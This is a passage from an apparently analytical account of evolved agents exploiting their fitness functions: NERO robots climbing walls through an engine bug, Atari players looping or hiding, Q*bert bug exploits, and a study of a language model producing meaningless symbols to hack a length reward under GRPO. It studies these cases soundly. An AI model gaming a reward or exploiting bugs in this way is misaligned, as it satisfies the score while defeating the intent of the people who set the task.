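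*Real-Time Neuroevolution in the NERO Video Game* (Stanley, Bryant and Miikkulainen, 2005) describes a game in which the player trains robots by placing enemies, gun turrets, flags and walls on a field, and moving sliders to reward or punish behaviours such as approaching an enemy, hitting a target or getting hit. For each behaviour, the game calculates how many standard deviations a robot is above or below the population's average. It multiplies each result by that behaviour's slider setting and adds the products to get the robot's fitness. In effect, the player defines the fitness function and can change it while evolution is running.

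Fifty robots train on the field at once. Standard NEAT would replace them all at the end of each generation, and the player would see every robot change its behaviour at the same moment. Stanley and colleagues therefore developed real-time NEAT, or rtNEAT, which replaces one robot's network at a time. Every 20 ticks of the game clock, the program does the following:

1. It divides each robot's fitness by the number of robots in its species, as in NEAT.
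2. It removes the network with the lowest adjusted fitness, considering only those that have played long enough for a fair evaluation (500 ticks).
3. It chooses a species at random, with a probability proportional to the species' average fitness, and breeds a new network from two of its members.
4. It puts the new network into the robot that has just lost its old one.

After every five replacements, the program also reassigns the robots to species and adjusts the compatibility threshold, aiming for four species.

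The program protects small species by using adjusted fitness to decide which network to remove. Suppose a robot in a species of 25 has a fitness of 50, and a robot in a species of two has a fitness of 10. Dividing by species size gives adjusted fitnesses of 2 and 5, so the program would remove the first robot's network before the second's, even though its raw fitness is five times higher. Over many replacements, each species' expected share of offspring is the same as in standard NEAT.

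Another reason Stanley and colleagues wanted diversity was that a team of identical robots would make the game boring. They found that species did sometimes behave differently, as in one maze where robots of one species took a route on the right while the other species went left. Some variety came from the game itself, because robots that all took the same path towards an enemy would collide and slow down.

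Useful skills still spread through the population even though species were kept separate. In ten runs of a basic exercise, 90 per cent of the robots had learned to reach an enemy after about 100 seconds on average. The designers wanted this because a player judges the whole team, not just its best robot. An exploit that helps robots reach an enemy could presumably spread just as widely.

### Walking up the walls

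*NERO* encourages players to put walls around their robots so that the robots learn to get past obstacles. Lehman and colleagues report that during development, the robots consistently evolved a wiggle that carried them up the vertical walls and over the top, which made the obstacles pointless. The cause was a bug in Torque, the commercial game engine that *NERO*'s developers had licensed to handle physics and graphics. The developers were a mostly volunteer team of more than 30 students, artists and researchers, according to Stanley in *AI Researchers Produce New Kind of PC Game*.

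The rewards probably favoured climbing. Suppose a player rewards robots for approaching an enemy behind a wall. A robot that walks around the wall may first have to move away from the enemy, which temporarily lowers its reward, while a robot that climbs can keep heading straight for the enemy. Stanley and colleagues list no slider for penalising robots that leave the ground, so a player who noticed the climbing may have had no direct way to discourage it.

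The wiggle may also have needed only a small change in behaviour. A robot that has learned to run straight at an enemy will push against any wall in its way. Its network already controls forward movement and turning, so mutation might only have to add rapid side-to-side turning, whereas walking around the wall takes a longer sequence of correct moves.

Dividing the population into species should have given the walkers some protection, at least if climbing was only moderately better. If one of four species climbs and its average fitness is 1.5 times that of each other species, it can expect about 17 of the 50 places, leaving about 11 for each species that walks. The game's scoring also limited a single climber's advantage. In a population of 50, no robot can be more than seven standard deviations above the average on any one measure, so climbing could not have earned the enormous scores that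 let an exploit overwhelm fitness sharing.

But the walkers could also have evolved the wiggle themselves, since an exploit that takes only a small mutation could arise independently in all four species. Crossbreeding could have spread it too, but *NERO*'s settings gave mating between species a probability of only 0.001. Lehman and colleagues don't say how many species climbed, so the robots may have evolved the wiggle separately, or one species of climbers may have grown and split until it replaced the rest.

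Overfitting probably doesn't explain the wiggle. Torque's physics is slightly random, so no two games are exactly alike, and the robots start each trial facing in random directions. The game also averages a robot's fitness over several trials. A wiggle that worked only from one position or with one exact sequence of movements would not have lasted.

The 2005 paper by Stanley and colleagues does not mention the wiggle, so the anecdote has no date or number of runs. The paper describes robots that learned to follow a wall until they found an opening, and that could then get through mazes they had not seen in training. Someone who read only that paper would conclude that rtNEAT had produced the intended behaviour without difficulty. The robots evolved the wiggle "consistently", which suggests that it was more than a single accident. Lehman and colleagues do not state which version of the search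 was used, although the 2005 paper presents rtNEAT as the basis of the game from the start.

The cause is a little less certain than the behaviour. In a March 2018 version of the anecdote, quoted in Improbable Research's *Artificial Life Breeds Surprising Duh Moments for Its Programmers*, the cause was "apparently" a little-known bug in Torque. The later version omits "apparently" but gives no technical explanation of the bug.

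After the team closed the loophole that let the robots climb the walls, the robots evolved to walk around them. The search was evidently able to find the intended solution when climbing no longer worked. This is the nearest thing to a controlled comparison in either account, although the team changed the game and not the diversity of the population.

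## Endless scoring in a study of 61 Atari games

Nobody ran the five-in-a-row player or *NERO* without diversity maintenance, but a later study from the University of Texas at Austin comes closer to such a comparison. In *A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing*, Hausknecht, Lehman and colleagues (2014) evolved players for 61 Atari 2600 games. They used four algorithms, three of which divided their populations into species. Some players could keep scoring for as long as the experimenters let the game run, and others survived by avoiding most of the action.

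### Four algorithms and three kinds of input

Each algorithm evolved a separate player for each game. A run lasted 150 generations of 100 players, or 15,000 games. A player's fitness was its score in a single game, and the reported result was the fitness of the best player in the last generation. The games ran on an emulator, a program that imitates the console. The emulator was deterministic, so the same actions always led to the same score and a second game would have added no information. The experimenters stopped any game still going after 50,000 frames (screen images), or about 13 minutes.

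The players were networks with one hidden layer, and their outputs controlled the joystick direction and the fire button. They had no memory, so a network always responded to the same input with the same action. Hausknecht and colleagues tried three kinds of input. With object input, a program recognised things such as cars or ghosts on the screen and passed their positions to the network on a coarse grid. With pixel input, the network received the colours on a finer grid. With noise input, it received random numbers unrelated to the game.

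The simplest algorithm, conventional neuroevolution (CNE), keeps the network's structure fixed and evolves its weights through mutation and crossover. Hausknecht and colleagues divided its population into species much as NEAT does, so the two algorithms differed only in that NEAT also changed the structure.

In HyperNEAT, each genome encodes a small network that sets the weights of the much larger network that plays the game. The small network takes the positions of two neurons and returns the weight of the connection between them, and the program runs it once for every connection. NEAT evolves the small networks, so HyperNEAT has species too. Only HyperNEAT could use pixel input, because the networks for that input had more than 900,000 weights, which made crossover too slow for the other algorithms.

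CMA-ES (Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy) draws each set of candidates from a bell-shaped probability distribution with a single centre. After the candidates have played, the algorithm moves the centre to a weighted average of the best ones and stretches the distribution in directions that have recently led to improvement. The candidates differ from each other, but they are not divided into species, so nothing protects a group that plays differently.

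### Loops that never run out

HyperNEAT found a loop in *Krull*, an adventure game with several screens. According to *A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing*, a University of Texas at Austin web page of videos that shares the paper's title, the player earns an extra life by surviving the Widow of the Web screen, loses a life while crossing the Iron Desert on a Fire Mare, and eventually returns to the web. Because the extra life replaces the one lost on each lap, the player keeps collecting points without getting any closer to the end of the game.

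Hausknecht and colleagues think this is probably a flaw in the game's design, because most Atari games award extra lives at score thresholds that get further apart. Suppose a player starts with three lives, each lap earns 5,000 points and then costs a life, and the game awards extra lives at 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 points. The player would lose its last life on the fifth lap, with 25,000 points. In *Krull*, every lap earns an extra life, so only the limit of 50,000 frames ended the game.

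A search that looks only a short way ahead would miss this loop. Hausknecht and colleagues compared their players with published results from two planning programs, which try out moves on the emulator before choosing one. The better planner averaged 5,037 points on *Krull*, against 23,890 for HyperNEAT with object input. One planner could look only about a third of a second ahead. The other could follow promising paths further, but a lap of the loop covers several screens. Evolution selects players by their total score at the end of the game, so it can favour a loop of any length.

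In *Elevator Action*, the player repeats a sequence of timed jumps and ducks that avoids bullets and defeats enemies. The paper doesn't name the algorithm that found this loop, but the University of Texas at Austin page identifies it as CNE. The page also notes that bullets sometimes touch the player and start its death animation without killing it, which may be a bug in the game. If so, the player's survival depends on a software fault, like the wall climbing in *NERO*.

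The endless score in *Gopher* is harder to call an exploit. The player defends a row of carrots from a gopher, and HyperNEAT's player protected its last carrot indefinitely by reacting quickly and hitting the gopher with a shovel. Hausknecht and colleagues doubt that a human could keep this up for long. But defending the carrots is the object of the game, so its designers would probably regard this as excellent play, even though they had not expected anyone to play so well for so long.

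All three strategies succeed because fitness is the scoring rate multiplied by survival time. Suppose a looping player earns 1 point every 10 frames, and a bolder player scores three times as fast but dies after 10,000 frames. At the limit of 50,000 frames, the looping player has 5,000 points and the bolder player has 3,000. If the experimenters had stopped every game at 10,000 frames, the looping player would have lost with only 1,000 points. With no limit, it would eventually outscore any player that dies. The time limit is therefore part of the fitness function, even if the experimenters chose it only to save computing time.

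### Players that stay out of danger

In *Beam Rider*, enemies attack along lanes. One evolved player moved the joystick rapidly left and right to hover between two lanes, where nothing could hit it. It had to return to a lane to shoot, which briefly exposed it to enemy fire. Hausknecht and colleagues classify this strategy as a use of the game its designers did not intend.

Hovering between lanes did not score especially well. On *Beam Rider*, HyperNEAT averaged 1,443 points and NEAT 1,900, compared with 415 for random play and 6,625 for the better planner. The best reported human score was 23,020. The strategy therefore appears to be both an exploit and a local optimum. It could still spread in the population because a player only has to outscore its current rivals, and one that avoids being hit has longer to collect points.

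The object input may have encouraged hiding, since staying out of enemies' reach is more useful to a player that can't detect them. The recognition program could identify only objects that the experimenters had encountered in their own games, so the network couldn't detect enemies that appeared later in *Beam Rider*.

Hausknecht and colleagues credit this exploit to HyperNEAT in their paper, but the University of Texas at Austin page credits it to NEAT and describes 250 generations of evolution instead of 150. The experimenters tried different numbers of generations, so the videos may come from runs other than those behind the paper's main results, and both algorithms may have found the strategy. In either case, the strategy evolved in a population divided into species.

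In *Kung Fu Master*, players are meant to explore the map and defeat enemies. A player evolved with CNE stayed in place and attacked the enemies that came to it. Its best score was 99,800, well above the best reported human score of 65,130. Enemies presumably keep arriving and are worth points wherever the player stands, so walking towards them adds risk without adding much to the score. Hausknecht and colleagues call such policies an expected result, in some sense, of an algorithm that optimises only the final score.

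CNE also beat the best human scores in *Bowling* and *Video Pinball*, although its average results across all games were among the worst. Hausknecht and colleagues suggest that extensions of simple-minded strategies are unexpectedly good in these two games and *Kung Fu Master*. Risi and Togelius attribute the three records to HyperNEAT playing from pixels. This seems to be a mistake, because HyperNEAT averaged 7,720 on *Kung Fu Master* and 0 on *Video Pinball* with pixel input.

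### Scores with and without species

Every exploit described so far came from CNE, NEAT or HyperNEAT, all of which divided the population into species. Speciation therefore did not prevent these strategies from becoming champions. Only CMA-ES, which did not use speciation, could help show whether it made them less common. The table gives the scores with object input.

| Game | HyperNEAT | NEAT | CNE | CMA-ES (no species) | Random play |
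|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Krull* | 23,890 | 20,338 | 6,102 | 25,909 | 1,780 |
| *Gopher* | 6,252 | 6,092 | 2,588 | 10,428 | 213 |
| *Elevator Action* | 21,600 | 32,820 | 32,460 | 23,320 | 4,027 |
| *Beam Rider* | 1,443 | 1,900 | 1,494 | 1,737 | 415 |
| *Kung Fu Master* | 47,820 | 87,340 | 83,080 | 78,960 | 553 |

CMA-ES had the highest score on *Krull* and *Gopher*, two of the three games with endless scoring, and it didn't have the lowest score on any of the five. But scores alone don't show whether its players used the same loops. The *Krull* scores hint that they did, since HyperNEAT, NEAT and CMA-ES all scored over 20,000 while CNE was close to the planner's 5,037, but CMA-ES could have reached its score another way. Neither the paper nor the web page describes how any CMA-ES player behaved, so the lack of a named exploit is not evidence that CMA-ES avoided exploits.

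Hausknecht and colleagues state in the main text that CMA-ES and CNE evolved networks with identical structures, but according to their list of parameters, the CMA-ES networks were much smaller. They had 20 hidden neurons and 580 to 3,560 weights, depending on the game, while the other algorithms' networks for object input had 80 hidden neurons and 7,120 to 52,640 weights. CMA-ES also received object positions on a grid of 4 by 5 cells instead of 8 by 10. Its good results on *Krull* and *Gopher* could therefore come from having fewer weights to tune, or from the way it samples candidates, rather than from the absence of species.

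Most of the evolved players' scores in the table appear to be averages of five trials. The table's caption describes them as results from a single run, but the parameter list gives five trials for almost every combination of algorithm and input. Atari scores are whole numbers, so HyperNEAT's score of 23,890.2 on *Krull* must be an average. All the evolved players' fractional scores are multiples of one fifth, and the only combination listed with a single trial, CNE with noise input, has only whole-number scores. CNE's record of 99,800 on *Kung Fu Master* is also higher than its score of 83,080 in the table, as expected if the table gives an average and the record is the best run.

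Averages of five runs are better evidence than single runs, but the paper does not give their spread. CMA-ES's lead over HyperNEAT was about 8 per cent on *Krull*, which could easily be chance. Its 67 per cent lead on *Gopher* is stronger evidence, but still rests on five runs of each method. The averages also don't show how often a loop occurred. HyperNEAT's average of 6,252 on *Gopher* could have come from four runs that scored 1,500 and one that scored 25,260, or from five runs that all scored about 6,000.

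CNE's population may also not have been divided into many species. All its networks have the same structure, so only differences in their weights can separate them into species, and these are rarely large enough to do so at NEAT's usual threshold. Hausknecht and colleagues don't list the threshold they used. If they kept the usual one, most of CNE's networks may have belonged to a single species, and its exploits in *Elevator Action* and *Kung Fu Master* would be weak evidence about whether speciation prevents exploits.

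HyperNEAT's species are probably an even poorer guide to behaviour than NEAT's, because the algorithm compares the small networks in the genomes rather than the large ones that play the games. Changing one connection in a small network can alter thousands of weights in the large one it generates.

### Playing from random noise

The noise input shows how far a player can get without any information about the game. Hausknecht and colleagues generated the random numbers from a fixed seed, so the network received the same noise in every game, and the emulator always started from the same state. A network could therefore evolve weights that turned the noise into a suitable series of actions. The experimenters included this condition to check whether their other players were doing more than memorising moves.

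For NEAT, the scores on four games with exploits or endless scoring, and on *Video Pinball*, were as follows.

| Game | Object input | Noise input | Noise as share of object score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Elevator Action* | 32,820 | 31,120 | 95% |
| *Kung Fu Master* | 87,340 | 57,820 | 66% |
| *Gopher* | 6,092 | 2,600 | 43% |
| *Krull* | 20,338 | 6,864 | 34% |
| *Video Pinball* | 253,986 | 426,194 | 168% |

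A NEAT player that received only noise scored almost as well on *Elevator Action* as one that received the positions of the objects. CNE's single run with noise input reached 30,300, or 93 per cent of its score with object input. This fits the description of the loop as a repeated sequence of timed jumps and ducks, which a player could perform without seeing the bullets if they always came at the same moments. *Gopher* depends more on reactions, and HyperNEAT's score on it fell by 80 per cent with noise input. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the experimenters did not report whether the players with noise input used the same loops.

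On *Video Pinball*, NEAT did better with noise as input than with objects, and scored more than seven times the best reported human score. So a very high score does not show that the player responds to the game at all. But players with noise input had the best score of any evolved player in only 7 of the 61 games. Across all the games, NEAT did significantly better with object input, and Hausknecht and colleagues conclude that the networks with object input had learned something more general than a fixed series of moves.

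Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, showed more clearly how much the players relied on memorised moves. They tested NEAT players that had evolved on the deterministic games, and replacing as few as one action in 200 with a random one drastically reduced the players' scores. This is overfitting, as in Courier when the experimenters move the houses. The loop in *Krull*, by contrast, would presumably be worth as many points on an emulator with some randomness, if a player was skilled enough to complete the laps. In *Elevator Action* the two failures may have occurred together, with memorised moves keeping the player inside an endless loop.

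Speciation does not prevent memorisation. It may preserve several different memorised sequences, but each keeps its full score as long as every game starts the same way.

### Programs that repeat one action

Some players do the same thing on every frame, so they don't need to memorise anything. In *Freeway*, a chicken has to cross a ten-lane road, and each crossing earns a point. *HyperNEAT-GGP* (Hausknecht, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2012), an earlier study of two Atari games, reports that a few of HyperNEAT's random first-generation networks tended always to press Up. The first generation's champions already averaged 26.4 points, and 250 generations of evolution raised this only to 27.4. Always pressing Up is crude but hardly an exploit, since it does get the chicken across the road.

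The shooting game *Centipede* rewards an even less responsive kind of play. In *Emergent Solutions to High-Dimensional Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Kelly and Heywood (2018) evolved teams of small computer programs instead of neural networks. In several games, some of their random first-generation programs outscored DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games through trial and error. In *Centipede*, a player that selects up, right and fire on every frame gets 12,890 points, compared with 8,390 for DQN and 11,963 for a professional games tester.

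Wilson, Luga and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving simple programs for playing Atari games*, found a similar player and could explain exactly how it worked, because they evolved programs made of simple mathematical operations that a person can read. One *Centipede* program from early in evolution ignored the screen completely and only moved down and left while firing. This worked because the bottom left corner is safe from most enemies. Programs from later generations used the screen to dodge approaching enemies, but most went back to the corner afterwards.

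These programs had not memorised a sequence of moves. In Wilson and colleagues' experiments, the emulator randomly skipped frames 25 per cent of the time and repeated the previous action. That disrupts any strategy that depends on exact timing, but not a program that always chooses the same action. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues had already argued that evaluations on Atari games should distinguish such "open-loop" behaviour, which does not depend on what happens in the game, from behaviour that responds to it.

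For *Kung Fu Master*, Wilson and colleagues evolved a program that mostly repeated a crouching punch and sometimes moved sideways. It scored up to 57,800. Crouching exposes the player to fewer attacks, and the crouching punch alone defeats the enemies and avoids half of the bullets. One of the researchers tried the strategy by hand and scored better than by playing normally.

This is very close to the strategy CNE found in the same game, although only the CNE search maintained diversity. Hausknecht and colleagues bred 100 networks and divided them into species. Wilson and colleagues kept a single parent, made nine mutated copies of it in each generation, and replaced the parent whenever a copy scored at least as well, so they had no population that could preserve a different strategy. This is not a controlled test, because the experiments also differed in their time limits and in the kind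 of program they evolved. Still, the similar outcomes suggest that the game's scoring influenced the strategy more than the presence or absence of species did.

Wilson and colleagues interpreted their programs' simple strategies as local optima where evolution can get stuck, and planned to encourage more varied play by rewarding novelty. That interpretation fits *Centipede*, where their programs averaged 24,708 points and Kelly and Heywood's method reached 34,732. Better strategies existed, and a more varied search might have found them. The interpretation is less convincing for *Kung Fu Master*, where the crouching programs averaged 57,400 and the best deep-learning system in their comparison scored 40,835. If crouching and punching is close to the best available way to score, a more varied search would find it again.

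## Two bugs in Q*bert found by an evolution strategy

In the Atari game *Q\*bert*, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms and completes a level by changing the colour of every platform. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) evolved networks to play this and seven other Atari games with an evolution strategy, a search that keeps a single network and moves it towards the random variations that score best. The search has no species or fitness sharing, but it found two exploits in *Q\*bert*, one of which earned nearly a million points.

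### A search around one network

The network receives the last four screen images, reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and returns a joystick action. It has about 1.7 million weights, which start at random. The program then repeats four steps:

1. It makes 798 copies of the current network and adds random numbers to the weights of each copy.
2. Each copy plays one game of up to 25,000 steps.
3. The program ranks the copies by score and keeps the best 50.
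4. It averages the random changes that produced those 50, giving better copies a larger share, and adds the average to the current network.

In symbols, the current network's weights θ become

θ + σ(w1·ε1 + w2·ε2 + … + w50·ε50)

where εi is the list of random numbers for the copy in i-th place, σ sets the size of the changes, and the share wi is proportional to log 50.5 − log i. The shares add up to 1. The best copy gets 8.2 per cent, the tenth 3.4 per cent and the fiftieth only 0.02 per cent. Chrabaszcz and colleagues call this the canonical evolution strategy, because it follows a basic design from the 1970s.

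The copies never become identical, because σ stays fixed. But they are all variations of one network, and the program discards them after every round. A group that plays differently therefore cannot survive and improve separately, as a species can in NEAT. Its members have no influence if they are not among the best 50. If two different strategies both reach the best 50, the program averages their changes, and the resulting network may play like neither.

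A huge score also has less effect here than under NEAT's proportional quotas, because a copy that earns a million points gets the same 8.2 per cent share as any other first-placed copy. An exploit gains influence when several copies find it at once. Ten exploiters out of 798 copies would take the top ten places and 51 per cent of the shares, and 50 exploiters would take all the shares.

### Luring an enemy off the platforms

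In the first exploit, the player collects some points and then stops trying to complete the level. It waits until an enemy is right next to it, then jumps off the pyramid. The enemy follows and dies, which earns points, and the player keeps repeating this.

The two versions of the paper explain this trick differently. In the early version, Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote that the player loses a life with each jump, but earns enough points from killing the enemy to win it back. In the published version, they describe a known bug in which, for unknown reasons, the game doesn't count the player's death. If the early account is right, the trick exploits a flaw in the scoring rules, like the loop in *Krull*, where the player also earned back the life lost on each lap. But the later account, that it is a software fault, is probably better, since the researchers had evidently learned by then that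 other people knew of the bug.

The experimenters let each game continue after the player lost a life, so that networks could learn strategies that span several lives. This choice may have helped the trick evolve. If the early account is right, a game that stopped at the first death would have ended after one kill.

### The blinking platforms

In the second exploit, the player completes the first level in a particular sequence and then jumps from platform to platform, apparently at random. The platforms start to blink and the score climbs rapidly, but the game does not advance to the second level as it should. Chrabaszcz and colleagues report a score of close to a million points by the time limit.

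They knew of no earlier report of this bug. According to the published version, the bug also occurred on an original Atari console, so the emulator did not cause it.

The player could not trigger the bug reliably. The experimenters tested the finished network in 30 games, each beginning with a random delay of up to 30 steps. It triggered the bug in 8 games and got low scores in the other 22.

### How much the runs differed

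For each game, Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three networks with the canonical strategy and three with their own version of OpenAI's evolution strategy, which updates the network using all the copies instead of the best 50. Each run took ten hours on 400 processors, which they label "5 hours" because 800 processors would have taken about that long. They also tested the networks at an earlier stage, labelled "1 hour". The table gives the average *Q\*bert* scores over 30 games, with standard deviations where the scores varied.

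| Rank of run | OpenAI method, 1 hour | Canonical, 1 hour | OpenAI method, 5 hours | Canonical, 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 8,275 | 8,000 | 12,775 | 263,242 ± 433,050 |
| Middle | 1,400 | 6,625 | 5,075 | 16,673 ± 6 |
| Worst | 1,250 | 5,850 | 4,300 | 5,137 ± 4,094 |

The researchers ranked the runs separately at each stage, so the best run after one hour may not be the best after five. OpenAI's published score after one hour of training was only 147.5.

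The run with the highest average must be the one that triggered the blinking platforms. If its 8 successful games had scores similar to one another, as did its 22 failures, the average and standard deviation imply roughly 970,000 to 980,000 points for a success and 2,000 to 6,500 for a failure. This run therefore did worse than the middle run in most games, and would have ranked below it if the experimenters had compared median scores instead of averages.

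After one hour of training, none of the three canonical runs averaged more than 8,000 points, and each got the same score in all 30 of its games, so none was triggering the bug even occasionally. The extra training allowed one run to find the bug, but an experimenter who stopped after an hour would have seen no sign of it.

The identical scores suggest that these networks played the same sequence of moves however long the opening delay lasted. The delay did affect the player that exploited the bug, which had apparently overfitted by learning a sequence that triggered the bug only from some starting positions.

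Three runs are too few to estimate how often the canonical strategy finds the bug, since one success in three is compatible with a true rate from about 1 to 90 per cent. The OpenAI method had no similar score in its three runs, but those are also too few to show that it is less prone to exploits. The paper doesn't identify the run that produced the enemy lure. That run may not be in the table, because the researchers also tried keeping between 10 and 400 of the copies instead of 50.

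### Restarts as a source of variety

Although each run searches around one network, the three runs start from different random weights and can end with very different strategies. Independent restarts are a simple form of diversity maintenance, like an island model without migration. They protect alternatives better than NEAT's species do in one respect, because an exploit in one run can't displace players in another. The exploiting run therefore had no effect on the middle run, which scored 16,673.

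Restarts also increase the chance that at least one run finds an exploit. If each run has probability p of finding it, the chance that at least one of k runs does so is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each run has a 10 per cent chance of finding the exploit, the chance that at least one run finds it is 27 per cent with three runs, 65 per cent with ten and 96 per cent with thirty. If one does, an experimenter who reports the run with the highest average score will usually report the exploit. On *Q\*bert*, the bug was found because the runs differed. The other two runs produced ordinary players, but these mattered only if someone examined them.

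Restarts can help more in games where the search gets stuck. Most runs in *Seaquest*, for example, settled on a poor strategy of staying underwater until the player runs out of oxygen. Chrabaszcz and colleagues suggest managing a group of searches and giving more resources to the promising ones. That could help in *Seaquest*, but in *Q\*bert* the extra resources would probably go to the run with the blinking platforms, because it would look by far the most promising.

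### From Atari networks to language models

Researchers have since applied evolution strategies to much larger networks. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models with up to 8 billion weights, which means they took models that could already produce text and trained them further on a particular task. Their group includes Miikkulainen, who co-developed NEAT, and Hodjat, whose signal-routing programs appear in the anecdote collection.

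The method is again a search around one network, but it makes only 30 copies per round and uses all of them. It weights each copy by how many standard deviations its reward lies above or below the average, so copies with below-average rewards push the network away from their own changes. In Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, it beat several versions of reinforcement learning, the usual trial-and-error method, on all seven models tested.

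Later work reduces the computation the method needs. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduces EGGROLL, which builds the random changes to each large table of weights from two much smaller tables. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026), Kaya and Hashemi describe a variant that tests each random change once instead of twice. With models of up to 14 billion weights, it did better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 settings and significantly worse in none.

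### A comparison on reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, researchers usually call exploits reward hacking. Qiu and colleagues compared the two approaches on this by training a model with 7 billion weights to give shorter answers. The reward depended only on length:

R = −|length of the answer − length of the shortest correct answer|

Qiu and colleagues trained on two questions, such as "Solve: 3 + 5 =", and tested on eight others. The reinforcement learning method was GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples several answers to a question and makes the better-than-average ones more likely. GRPO can include a penalty for moving away from the original model. They measured that movement by KL divergence, which increases as the model's probabilities for the next piece of text move further from the original's. They ran each setting four times, with 30 answers or 30 copies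 per round.

| Method | Penalty setting | Average reward | KL divergence | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 | 0.861 | in some runs |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | in some runs |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | none reported |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | none reported |
| Evolution strategy, smaller changes | no penalty | 0.889 | 0.274 | none |
| Evolution strategy, larger changes | no penalty | 0.919 | 0.813 | none |

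With little or no penalty, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols instead of words. The evolution strategy never did, even without a penalty. It also earned rewards as high as GRPO's, so weaker search alone does not explain why it avoided the hack.

The evidence is thin, however, because it comes from one model, one reward and eight runs of the evolution strategy across two settings. No hacking in eight runs is compatible with a true hacking rate of about 30 per cent. Qiu and colleagues don't state how many GRPO runs hacked the reward, and they left those runs out of the averages. A modest penalty also stopped the hacking in GRPO.

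A more basic limit of the experiment is that hacking earned no more reward than answering correctly. The correct answer to "3 + 5 =" is "8", which gets the highest possible reward, but so does any other single character. The experiment therefore tested which of two equally rewarded behaviours each method settled on. In *Q\*bert*, by contrast, an evolution strategy found an exploit that, when successful, scored almost 60 times as much as the median run.

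The evolution strategy's low KL divergence may not carry over to other tasks either. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights on four tasks in turn, using an evolution strategy or GRPO without a penalty. They did not test for reward hacking. On the first task the evolution strategy again had the lower divergence, 0.21 against 0.38. But later training on mathematics changed the model's answers to chemistry questions by 0.62, compared with 0.01 under GRPO. They conclude that the advantage is "not universal".

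They trace this to random drift. When the reward doesn't depend on some combination of weights, the random changes to it do not cancel out exactly, and the remainders build up from round to round. The total change should then have a size of

√(α²dT/N)

where α is the step size, d the number of weights, T the number of rounds and N the number of copies. With their settings (0.00075, about 4 billion, 100 and 30), this comes to about 87 after the first task and 173 after all four. They measured 87.28 and 173.00, so nearly all of the change was drift. GRPO's total was 1.84. Drift can damage abilities that the reward ignores: on a test of general knowledge, the evolution strategy's model fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent, while GRPO's rose to 78.3. On a test of following instructions, though, the evolution strategy's model improved and GRPO's got slightly worse.

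### Why averaging might prevent some exploits

Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of hacking. One is that GRPO chooses each piece of an answer partly at random, which gives it many chances to produce a symbol that hacks the reward. The evolution strategy instead randomly changes the weights once per copy, and each copy then always picks the most likely next piece.

Their main explanation is that an evolution strategy favours networks whose variations also do well. Suppose a network that uses an exploit earns a reward of 1, but 27 of its 30 random variations can no longer use the exploit and earn 0. Another network plays as intended, and it and all its variations earn 0.8. The first network's variations average only 0.1, so the search favours the second network. If this is right, the protection comes from averaging over many similar networks, not from maintaining a diversity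 of strategies. It would also work only against fragile exploits, because a network whose exploit survives random changes to the weights keeps its high average.

The blinking platforms appeared in only 8 of 30 games, which makes the exploit look fragile, although those games varied the start and not the weights. But the bug earned so many points that the player's average would have been higher than the middle run's even if it had worked in only one game out of 50. The canonical strategy also uses only the best 50 of its 798 copies, so an exploit that works for just over 6 per cent of them can fill all 50 places, however badly the other copies play. Using all the copies, as Qiu and colleagues do, should make a search less likely to favour exploits that usually fail.

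## A deceptive maze: NEAT with and without novelty search

NEAT's species are meant to give weaker strategies time to improve, but none of the game studies isolates how well this works when the score misleads the search. Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, tested this more directly by evolving simulated robots in mazes where driving towards the goal leads into dead ends. One version of NEAT selected robots that finished near the goal, while another, called novelty search, selected robots that finished where few others had. In the harder of two mazes, the goal-based version succeeded in 3 of 40 runs and novelty search in 39 of 40.

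Both versions kept NEAT's species and fitness sharing, so the experiment tests whether these are enough to get a population out of a local optimum.

### A score that leads into dead ends

A neural network steers the robot. Six sensors measure the distance to the nearest obstacle in different directions, and four others show the direction of the goal, even through walls. The robot has 400 time steps, and it solves the maze if it finishes within five units of the goal.

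In the version that selects for closeness, fitness depends only on where the robot finishes:

f = 300 − d

where d is the straight-line distance to the goal. The constant keeps every fitness positive.

In an empty room, this score would be a good guide, because any robot that got closer to the goal would also be closer to solving the task. In the medium maze, some dead ends lie near the goal, but a robot can score higher by completing part of a more winding route. The hard maze is more deceptive because the search has to pass through robots with much lower scores before it finds one that reaches the goal. A robot that gets halfway along the correct route can therefore score less than one that drives straight into a dead end.

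In *Abandoning Objectives*, their fuller account of the experiments, Lehman and Stanley (2011) compare this kind of problem to a Chinese finger trap. You have to push your fingers together before you can free them, although the obvious move is to pull them apart.

### Rewarding new end positions

Novelty search ignores the distance to the goal. It scores a robot by how much its behaviour differs from that of other robots, and in the maze a robot's behaviour means its end position. The novelty of robot x is

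ρ(x) = (dist(x, μ1) + … + dist(x, μk)) / k

where μ1 to μk are the k nearest end positions in the current population and in an archive of earlier robots. Lehman and Stanley set k to 15.

An invented example with k = 2 shows how the two scores can rank robots differently. The robots start at (0, 0), the goal is at (0, 100), and there is a dead end around (0, 80). Four earlier robots ended at (0, 0), (0, 80), (0, 83) and (−4, 80), so three are in the dead end. The table compares three new robots with those four.

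| Where the new robot finishes | Fitness | Distances to the two nearest | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the dead end, at (0, 80) | 280 | 0 and 3 | 1.5 |
| Near the start, at (0, 6) | 206 | 6 and 74 | 40 |
| In a side corridor, at (60, 0) | 183 | 60 and 100 | 80 |

Fitness ranks the dead end first and the side corridor last, and novelty reverses that order. If the correct route begins in the side corridor, novelty search favours the robot that has found it. But once two robots have finished at (60, 0), a third that finishes there has a novelty of 0, so later robots have to finish somewhere else to score well.

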